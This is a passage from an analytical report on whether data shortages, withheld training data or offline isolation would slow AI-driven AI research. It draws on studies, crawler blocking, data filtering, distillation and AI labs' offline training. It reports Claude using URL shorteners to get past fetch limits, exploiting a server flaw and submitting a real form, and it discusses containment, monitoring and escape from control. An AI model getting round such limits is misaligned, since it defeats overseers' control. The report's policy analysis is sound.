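Cunningham and colleagues quantified the main loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. In their data, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress accelerates if those 4.5 points at least double the amount of research done, a gain of about 15% per point.

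The actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think four is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

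This is evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But the gain per point has been rising, and an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the latest models. The threshold is uncertain as well:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point |
| --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Scarce data halves the effect of better algorithms on capability | 31% |
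| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, with research effort still tripling | 7% |

The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold rate would put the threshold below 9%. But Ho's figure includes gains from better data, so it is too high for this purpose if those gains cannot continue. The model can show which measurements matter, but the published ones are not good enough to determine whether a self-sustaining acceleration is near.

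Cunningham and colleagues list dependence on data as one reason to doubt an acceleration. They suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but AI systems might help produce much more of the data developers use after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning environments. They also describe an acceleration limited to tasks with clear scores, such as optimizing algorithms, while a lack of data holds back other abilities. That would fit Reed's view that work outside AI research needs its own experience.

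### Data compared with computing power

Experiments in AI research need computing power. Many experiments can share the same data, but each needs its own computing power, so a huge number of automated researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Whether that happens depends on how well they can replace experiments with more or better thinking.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used how AI companies divided their spending to estimate how well computing power and research labor can replace each other. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using a lot more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that computing power can replace research labor. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means the two can largely replace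 each other, while a value below 1 means a shortage of either holds research back, however much there is of the other.

Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first counted total computing power for research and gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If labor and computing power matter equally, and automation multiplies research labor by 100 while computing power stays the same, effective research effort would rise about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

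The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated some salaries from job postings, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Any other constant ratio would give the same results, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

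Computing power might also limit progress by limiting the size of the final training run. If the most important inventions help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, developers may have needed growing computing power to benefit from them. Davidson says that software progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing. This would halve r and could well prevent an explosion, but he counts it as a limit on computing power. Halving the central estimates cited by Chan and colleagues would put them all below 1. Even without halving, the estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval includes values below 1 in two of the three fields.

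Epoch AI's Ho leans against very rapid acceleration for this reason, but still sees about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year. He also points out that gains from better data may depend less on the size of the training run. If Millidge is right about the past, an explosion might be possible largely through better reinforcement learning environments. The evidence that human data is important would also suggest that computing power is less of a limit.

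On balance, limited computing power looks like a more serious obstacle to AI that does AI research than lack of data. Several lines of evidence suggest that fixed computing power could keep r below 1, while the data problems would do so only if AI systems could not make good new data or if the handicap kept growing. Chan and colleagues see mixed evidence on computing power and expect the data constraint to vary a lot between fields. It should be relatively mild in AI research, where systems can test their own ideas quickly, and worse in fields such as biology.

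The two limits are also connected, because making new data takes computing power. Suppose a system invents a technique and its developer wants a million varied examples of its use, at 10,000 tokens each. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10^21 operations to write them and 6 × 10^21 to train on them. The 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example could do both in less than four minutes. If the model wrote 100 tokens of reasoning for every token it kept, the job would take only about an hour and a half.

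But untested examples could be wrong. If each one came from a real experiment of 10^19 operations, about the size of the largest in Patel and Han's study, the experiments would take 10^25 operations and about three days. At 10^21 operations each, they would take more than nine months. The compute and time needed to master a new technique therefore depend mainly on how small an experiment can be and still give a reliable result. Whitfill and Wu's opposite results come from much the same uncertainty.

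## Would withholding training data slow AI progress?

A shortage of data would probably not stop AI that does AI research, but people could try to make the shortage worse. Website owners can block the crawlers that collect training text, or sue over copyright. Developers can leave chosen subjects out of their training sets, and governments could require them to. Experts and companies can refuse to provide the demonstrations and records that developers now pay for.

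### Why limiting data might work

If a system cannot observe the world without help, as Benthall argued, the people who control its data can limit its progress. Luuk bases a policy on a similar idea, and writes an AI system's power to affect the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control (the actions the system is able and allowed to take). Limiting knowledge keeps the first two terms small however intelligent the system is, but limiting control keeps all three small, so Luuk gives priority to limiting control, then knowledge.

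Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without the algebra, calculus and measurements of the next two thousand years. Luuk therefore recommends choosing training data carefully, dividing up the sources a system may search, and keeping critical information secret.

Luuk's simulation gives weaker support than Luuk suggests to the idea that withholding training data would slow AI progress. A superintelligent agent that began with 70% of the relevant knowledge took about 13 time units to finish. One that began with only 10% took 10.5 when its tests were equally fast. The long delays appeared only when tests were slow. The two cases also differed in other ways, so the simulation does not show how much missing knowledge alone slows an agent.

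Bostrom doubted that withholding information was a reliable safeguard, because a superintelligence could infer a lot from very little evidence. Luuk replies that such inferences still need testing. This reply is good for drug research but weaker for AI research, where many tests are quick. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. This is only a request, but Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, can also block crawlers outright. In September 2026, 17% of the sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training, while fewer than 1% blocked search engines, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026).

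Default settings for AI crawlers are becoming stricter. In *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, Constantin (2026) reported that Cloudflare would start blocking training crawlers from pages with advertising on September 15 unless the owner chose otherwise. Cloudflare also planned to pay publishers whose content shaped an AI system's answer. In *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, Rijo (2026) explains that by August, sites funded by advertising already disallowed AI training by default.

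Many website owners had put up with training crawlers because they feared disappearing from search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls, shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let a site refuse training and still appear in search. Microsoft plans to have its search engine, Bing, follow them from early 2027. Blocking will probably become more common now that it carries less risk for owners.

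Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, directly measured how much a model loses when sites block AI crawlers, which is hard to infer from the share of sites that do. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and the other on 100 billion tokens from the reduced one.

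The model trained without the refused sites averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, and the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%. The lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande. Without that test, the model trained on everything is ahead, 41.4% to 41.1%. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

These differences are small partly because people copy text from site to site. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long identical passage with a page from the *New York Times* website. After Fan and colleagues removed the sites that refused crawlers, including the newspaper's own, the figure was still 0.267%. Some of these matches were whole articles that bloggers had republished.

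Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding medical sites that had refused permission raised its score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research knowledge, from 61.4% to 63.0%. Its score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter training run, the same sites did not help on PubMedQA. A few large publishers hold a lot of the best medical text, so what they withhold is harder to replace than a newspaper's articles.

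### Training only on openly licensed text

A copyright law that required permission for all text could remove far more of it than robots.txt does. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model could be if it used only public-domain text and text whose owners allow anyone to reuse it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, they collected 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, program code and transcripts of more than a million videos. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, or one-sixteenth of what DeepSeek used.

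Kandpal and colleagues' first model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. On more than half of the tests, it beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as Meta's first Llama. It was especially good at programming but did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical tasks. The researchers suggest this is because people describe such things on personal blogs and on pages about hobbies and sports, where open licenses are rare.

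A second model trained on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mixture about twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources. It was still competitive with Llama 2. Both models were well behind Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the license restriction, since Qwen3 also had a far larger training budget and newer methods.

The corrected scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how losing ordinary text would affect training. Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens but lost access to some of the text. The developer could compensate by training a larger model on what remains.

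| Text withheld | Increase in loss at the same size | Model size needed to compensate | Training compute for that model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 0.001 | 1.05 times | 0.96 times |
| 50% | 0.011 | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| 90% | 0.048 | 25 times | 2.5 times |

Training takes slightly less computation in the first two rows because the planned model was smaller than the best size for its training budget. Losing half the text matters mainly because every answer then takes 1.6 times as much computation. A model 25 times larger would be far too expensive for most uses.

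The developer could instead train on the remaining text repeatedly. If half is left, two passes over it would be nearly as good as one pass over the full original text. If a tenth is left, ten passes would be worth about as much as one pass over 78% of the original text under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, though the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition.

The developer could also look for other text. Half of the indexed web would still contain about 255 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is good enough to use, that leaves 25 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion in DeepSeek's training set. None of these calculations apply if the missing text contains nearly everything written on some subject.

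Copyright owners may also prefer to be paid for their work rather than withhold it. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Leading developers already spend billions a year on data, so they could probably pay that much, but a university or a new company could not. Requiring payment might therefore slow the leading developers only a little while forcing out some of their competitors.

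### Removing a chosen subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to try to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Another language model listed telltale terms, and a simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of the material for the final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

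The result was hard to measure because answers to multiple-choice tests can be easy to guess. On the public test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On subjects other than biology, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

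The gap in the filtered models' knowledge was also hard to fill. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed, and the models still had much less knowledge of the material than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training a model on the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

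However, the filtered models could still use knowledge they had not learned in training when it was included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when each question came with the paper's abstract.

In principle, a developer or regulator could use the same method to slow AI research by removing papers and code about machine learning. This would be much harder to do well because the subject overlaps with ordinary programming, statistics and mathematics. A broad filter would damage skills that customers pay for, while a narrow one would leave the model a lot of relevant material to learn from.

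Filtering works best against people who don't have the removed text or the means to train on it at length, but the developer has both. If the documents O'Brien and colleagues removed were of average length, they came to about 47 billion tokens, and training on them once would take about a twelfth of the original computation. A developer could therefore undo its own filter with fairly little computation, so a rule requiring filtering would depend on inspectors checking what the developer trained on afterward.

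### What these experiments cannot show about leading models

All three experiments used far less computation than a leading model takes. The table compares them with DeepSeek's larger model, estimating computation at six operations per parameter per token.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | DeepSeek's model took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues, main comparison | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^20 | 11,000 times as many |
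| Fan and colleagues, medical comparison | 1.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 630 times as many |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 430 times as many |
| Kandpal and colleagues, longer run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 120 times as many |

A small model may be too weak to show the effect of removing a source. In the main comparison by Fan and colleagues, both models scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On a common-sense test with five options per question, both scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Removing a good source could hardly lower such scores. Fan and colleagues also point out that larger models memorize more, so they might lose more when a source is missing. But a larger model may also be better at piecing a fact together from the remaining sources.

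None of the experiments removed the expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning tasks that leading developers use after pretraining. They also tested mainly knowledge and short programming problems, not the ability to carry out research. They are good evidence that opt-outs at the level of early 2025 did little harm to models' general knowledge, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen if experts stopped cooperating.

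### Experts and companies that hold back

Losing expert data could set a developer back more than losing web pages, because much expert data has no substitute on the web. Reinforcement learning alone would not fill the gap, since people in the relevant profession usually have to help design the tasks.

A boycott would have to be nearly complete to work, though. Suppose a developer needs 300 accountants to teach a model some skill, and a country has 100,000 of them. The boycott fails if just 0.3% of them take the job, and the developer can keep raising its offer until they do. Refusal is much more effective when few people have the knowledge. If only 50 people understand a step in chipmaking and they all work for one company, that company can keep the knowledge to itself.

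People can also withhold knowledge without meaning to. Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez, in *Our AI design choices in 2024 could preclude "Powerful AI" in 2030*, warn that AI may destroy the communities that produced its training data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, weekly posts on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. People who get an answer from a chatbot don't visit the site, so they never start contributing. Those who lose income to automation may also have less time for volunteer work.

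Vincent and colleagues illustrate the danger with invented but plausible numbers. If one visitor in 100 writes something, and one contribution in 100 is especially good, a site needs 10,000 visits for each good document. At 600 tokens per document, 6 billion tokens of such text would take 100 billion visits. Stack Overflow reported 257 million visits a month, so collecting that much would take about 32 years, or about 65 if visits fell by half.

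Withholding new training data seems unlikely to make AI weaker in 2030 than it was in 2024, although some people conclude that it could. Developers keep the text they already have and can train every new model on it. The more realistic danger is that a programming language released in 2029 will never get the millions of public questions and answers that older languages have.

Vincent and colleagues concede that developers might pay people for equivalent data or replace some of it with reinforcement learning. Developers can also collect data from their chatbots' users. A programmer who once posted a question in public now asks a chatbot, and the company that runs it can often see whether the answer worked. If its contracts allow training on these conversations, the company gains data that would once have been public. Falling contributions to the public web would then hurt small developers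 and academic researchers more than the companies with the most users.

### Copies, released models and distillation

Withholding data works poorly once it has been published. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and its crawler follows the robots.txt rules a site has in place on the day it visits. A newspaper that began refusing crawlers in 2024 may therefore still have years of articles in the archive. Courts could order developers to delete their copies, but someone would have to find every copy, including those held abroad.

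Much of the same knowledge is in models that people can already use or download. A developer with no web text could have such a model generate training text. If the model had 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, producing 10 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the number used to train DeepSeek's model. The text would contain errors and miss many rare facts, but it would still pass on a great deal of what people had written.

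Distillation, or training one model on another's output, became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had already complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), which also reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm promises.

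Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It can also take very little data and compute. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, the 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example could train the model on all of them in little more than a second.

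Later projects were more ambitious. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's models to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. Another group had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

A US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao,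 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese models.

A developer that is catching up can use distillation to replace a lot of withheld data, including some expert data, because the stronger model it copies has already learned from the experts. Distillation is less useful to the leading developer, which has no better model to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. So if people managed to withhold some new kind of data from every company, the leader would slow down, and its followers could still catch up.

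### Data compared with chips

Governments that want to slow AI could restrict computing power instead. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms, for four reasons. The table shows whether the same reasons apply to ordinary web text.

| Test | AI chips | Web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
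| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes, large projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity | Rarely, since a copy looks like any other stored file |
| Can someone deny access to it? | Yes, a seller can refuse to deliver a chip | Only until the first copy gets out |
| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, in chips and operations per second | They can count tokens, but the count says little about value |
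| Do a few companies supply it? | Yes, a few firms dominate chip design, the most advanced manufacturing machines and production | No, billions of people write it |

Expert data does better on some of these tests. A company can easily deny others its internal records as long as it keeps them secure. Developers also get many of their demonstrations and training tasks from a few specialized suppliers, which a government could license or inspect. But a developer could respond by hiring experts such as accountants directly, which is much easier than building a chip factory.

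Regulating chips has its own problems. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, that some dangerous systems need little hardware, and that buyers will look for ways around the rules. Strict controls could also threaten privacy and concentrate power.

Distillation weakens chip controls too. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, while Chinese developers were using American models to get more out of the chips they had. But distillation still requires computing power, so the controls have some effect. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute policy, and restricting chips looks like a much better way to do that than restricting data.

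### How much difference the timing makes

Withholding data could slow AI progress the most before AI systems automate AI research, because developers still depend on people to show models how to do skilled work. Even then, the choice of data matters more than the amount. Developers would hardly notice losing the 8% of text that Fan and colleagues removed. If they lost 90% of ordinary text and made up for it with larger models, they would need about 2.5 times as much training compute. At the recent growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, that would delay them by seven or eight months, and the models would also be very expensive to run.

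A successful boycott by experts such as lawyers and doctors could delay AI in their own professions by years. It would delay an intelligence explosion much less, because AI research does not depend on law or medicine. The experts who matter most for an intelligence explosion are AI researchers and engineers. Many of them work for AI developers, which own their code and experiment records. Outside researchers could stop publishing, which would deprive developers of some ideas, but developers could continue with their own.

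Early in the automation of AI research, human data would still be useful, particularly for teaching AI systems which experiments are worth running. If withholding it made every step of the earlier 24-month example take 20% longer, the series would take about 29 months and still accelerate. A boycott could prevent that acceleration only if the slowdown it caused kept growing. The slowdown would more likely shrink, because AI systems would gradually take over the work of making training data. A boycott could matter more if AI systems turned out to be bad at that work, since developers would then need people at every step.

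Withholding is also slow to take effect. Blocking began to spread quickly in mid-2023, and a year and a half later it covered only 8% of the text in FineWeb-Edu. Court cases and new laws can take years. If the early stage lasted only a year or two, measures that began after it started might come too late. Rules about new expert data would have to be in place beforehand, and would work only if the main AI-producing countries adopted them.

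Late in the process, systems might learn a skill from as few examples as a person needs. A developer that once needed data from 300 accountants might then need it from only three, in which case a boycott by 100,000 accountants would fail if three of them broke it. Withholding published text would matter even less, since the systems would already have learned from it. Companies could still slow the spread of AI into their own industries by keeping their records private, but this would not stop AI research inside the developer's data centers.

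Keeping records private would also come to depend on computer security, because a sufficiently capable system might take them without permission. Luuk concedes that limits on knowledge and control cannot stop a system that gets around them before anyone can respond.

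## Would cutting off live internet access slow it?

A system disconnected from the outside world could not take records from other people's computers, search the live web, download software or write to anyone. It would keep what it had learned in training. The slowdown would depend on how much of its work uses the internet, and how much of that work a saved copy of the web could support.

### What a disconnected system loses

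Older facts are the easiest part of live internet access to replace. Models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored, so they benefit from looking up even old information. A saved page works as well as a live one for this. The developer could keep the sixty disks of text from the earlier worked example beside its chips and run its own search engine over them.

A saved copy, though, leaves out whatever the crawler missed and everything published since. It also preserves what a website displayed but not the program behind it. For example, a saved copy of an airline's site shows the fares from the day the crawler visited, but it can't be used to look up a fare for a different route. Developers can build working replicas of popular sites, but only of the ones they think of in advance.

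Most programs rely on code libraries that other people wrote, and installing one library often means downloading several more. An AI developer can copy the main public collections before cutting off internet access. If a library is missing from the copy, the AI system has to write a replacement or wait for staff to bring it in.

Contact with people has no good offline substitute. A disconnected system cannot ask a researcher which settings an experiment used, hire an expert or rent more chips. It also cannot find out how people outside respond to what it does, such as whether customers buy a product or maintainers accept its changes to a program.

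Luuk defines a system's accessible knowledge as whatever it can read with its initial permissions, without running experiments or breaking in anywhere. By that definition, a web archive on the developer's disks is part of the system's knowledge. Disconnecting the system from the internet would mainly reduce what it can do, which Luuk calls its control.

### Scores with and without tools

Test scores give a rough idea of how much a model gains from looking things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised Kimi K3's score by 12.5 points, to 56.0%, a net gain equal to about 22% of the questions it missed without them. The model would probably lose less than that by going offline, because it could still run code and search a saved copy of the web.

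To separate the gain from search from the gain from running code, a developer could test the same model in four ways. The scores here are invented:

| Tools | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Code only | 45% |
| Search only | 50% |
| Code and search | 53% |

In this example, search adds 10 points to a model with no tools but only 8 to a model that can run code, because either tool is enough to answer some of the questions. A disconnected model could still run code, so 8 points is the better estimate of what it would lose. It would probably lose less if it could search a saved archive, at least on questions about settled knowledge.

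Live search can also raise a score by finding the answers to the test. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are available online. Suppose searches turned up leaked answers to 5% of them, and the model would otherwise have missed those as often as the rest. The leaks would add about 2.8 points, nearly a quarter of the gain that Kimi K3 got from its tools. (This shows how much a small leak could matter. It is not an estimate for Kimi K3.)

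Blocking the pages with the answers helps only if the model cannot get around the block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. If the model uses a saved archive instead of the live internet, the developer can delete the answers from the archive.

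Even a clean measurement would be weak evidence about research, because researchers are usually looking for something nobody has found yet, rather than a known answer that someone may have published, as with an exam question.

### Training on a saved web

Kurfürst (2026), in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI companies had until recently called disconnecting AI development from the internet almost unfeasible. OpenAI has since disconnected part of its AI development. Isolation has failed in practice, and after one failure the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026.

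OpenAI now trains its most advanced ("frontier") models without live internet access. In all frontier reinforcement learning, the models practice searching, browsing and using web applications on saved and indexed pages, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*. OpenAI calls this an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the rule will stay until OpenAI has better safeguards. The machines still have some outside links, which OpenAI needs to run and monitor its tests. Anthropic cut off live access for all its internal evaluations on October 9.

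Saved pages might even make some training faster. Suppose a model practices on 100,000 search tasks, attempts each one 500 times and opens 20 pages per attempt, for a total of a billion page views. If a tenth of those views went to one large reference site that allowed one page per second, loading them would take more than three years. A developer with a saved copy has to download each page only once. The pages also stay the same across attempts, so changes to websites do not affect the scores.

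OpenAI's experience is good evidence that reinforcement learning on leading models can continue without a live internet connection, but much weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. Only the research stage is offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, models in staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

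OpenAI's staff, and the AI systems that help them build the next model, can therefore still go online. The staff can read new papers and refresh the saved pages. OpenAI has shown that a model can train offline inside a company that is otherwise connected. It had also been using this practice for only about nine weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to reveal a modest slowdown.

The change delayed OpenAI's research. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then checked the other kinds of work one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. In August, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research"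 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Those delays came mainly from rebuilding and checking the systems, not from losing access to information on the web. A developer that had designed its clusters to run offline from the start would have avoided much of this work.

### An AI research project run offline

Suppose a team of AI agents has to find a training method that needs half as much computing power. The agents have a saved copy of the web, copies of the main code libraries, and 1,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. They plan three rounds of experiments:

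| Round | Runs | Operations per run | Time for the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small trials | 5,000 | 10^19 | 1.4 days |
| Medium trials | 200 | 10^21 | 5.8 days |
| Final tests | 3 | 10^23 | 8.7 days |

The experiments take about 16 days in total, and none of them needs an internet connection, because the agents train on saved text and measure the results on more of it. Reading older papers, proposing ideas, writing code and analyzing results also continue at nearly full speed.

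Cutting off live access would slow some tasks. If a library has a bug that its maintainers fixed last week, the agents have the source code but must work out the fix themselves. If a paper leaves out an important setting, they cannot ask its author and must find a good value by experiment. At 10^19 operations per trial, testing 100 values would take about 42 minutes, so the delay is short for small models. For a setting that matters only in the largest runs, each trial would take almost three days.

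Other tasks stop without live internet access. The agents cannot hire experts to write demonstrations, rent more chips for a final test or see how customers react to the new model. Staff could do these things for them, but that brings people back into the process.

Waiting for people could cause more delay than the missing information. Suppose the project would otherwise take 16 days, but it needs 20 items from outside, and staff take a day to fetch and check each one. If the agents have to wait for each item before asking for the next, the project takes 36 days. If they ask for everything at once and run other experiments in the meantime, they might lose only a day or two.

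A fixed wait slows a faster system by a larger factor. With ten times as many chips, the experiments would take 1.6 days, and 20 separate one-day waits would make the project almost 14 times as long. Luuk found a similar effect in simulations where some steps needed approval. When tests were quick and no step needed approval, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. With ten steps that needed approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The exact figures depend on how long Luuk made the approvals take, but any agent that wastes less time on bad ideas will spend a larger share of its time waiting.

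Checking everything by hand would also take a lot of people. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞. If each agent asked for one item a day and a reviewer could check 50, the work would take 200 reviewers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. At the same rates, a million agents would need 20,000 reviewers. A developer in a hurry would probably automate the checks, which would remove most of the delay.

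### How quickly the saved copy ages

A saved copy of the whole web goes out of date slowly, measured by the share of text it lacks. If the indexed web grows by 10% a year, a year-old copy lacks about 9% of the text then available. The copy falls behind much faster in a young research field. If the number of papers in the field doubles every two years, the copy lacks 16% of them after six months and 29% after a year. Prices and news can be out of date within minutes, while most of mathematics hardly goes out of date.

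We can put a rough upper limit on how much isolation would set back AI research. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, and all of this progress happens outside the isolated project. The project would need 1.3 times as much computing power as a group with up-to-date methods after three months, and 2.8 times as much after a year. The real disadvantage would be smaller, because the agents would make discoveries of their own and leading developers do not publish all of theirs.

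Losing access to outside research would matter even less in an intelligence explosion. If the isolated system made progress ten times as fast as everyone else put together, a year of outside research would be worth about five weeks of its own work. Old information would therefore slow such a system only a little, though waiting for approval would slow it a lot.

The developer could also update the copy without connecting the system to the internet. Even at the highest estimate of the indexed web's growth, a week of new text is only about 4 terabytes, so someone could carry it in on a single disk. A rule against live access would do little to make a system's information out of date unless it also banned these updates. Banning them would amount to withholding data, and would be just as hard to enforce.

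### Containing a system and slowing it

Disconnecting a system from the internet makes more sense as a way to contain it than to slow it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection), for some tests and uses of AI systems that do AI research. The aim would be to stop a model's parameters or sensitive results from leaking, and to keep a system that tried to escape human control from acting in the world.

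They also list measures for controlling the pace of research. Governments could require developers to have adequate safeguards before continuing, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research in a data center.

OpenAI isolates its research models partly for containment, because it does not think it can yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI applies stricter controls in research partly because the models have not finished their safety training and reviews. OpenAI also sometimes runs them in larger groups than customers can, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually.

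A saved copy of the web can prevent incidents like the ones Anthropic reported. With live access during tests and internal use, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. On a saved copy, Claude would have had no outside server to run commands on, and no organization would have received the form. The model could still have read almost all the same pages.

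Containing a system also calls for a different design from slowing it by limiting its information, because containment depends mostly on restricting what the system can send out rather than what it can receive. A link that carried data only inward could give a system every new paper and still prevent it from acting online. Containment would still be imperfect, because people would have to read the system's results to use them, and the system might influence what they did next.

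Containment can slow research a little by using up computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the model use it monitored. Even if that overhead applied to all of a developer's work, the developer would make up the difference in about ten weeks if its computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity does. The delay would stay at about ten weeks rather than grow over time.

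Stopping the machines would affect the pace much more directly than cutting off internet access. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of how the researchers wrote their programs. A government could slow AI research more with authority over a system like this than with a ban on web access, if it could verify that the system covered all the chips.

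### Biology, commerce and other work outside the data center

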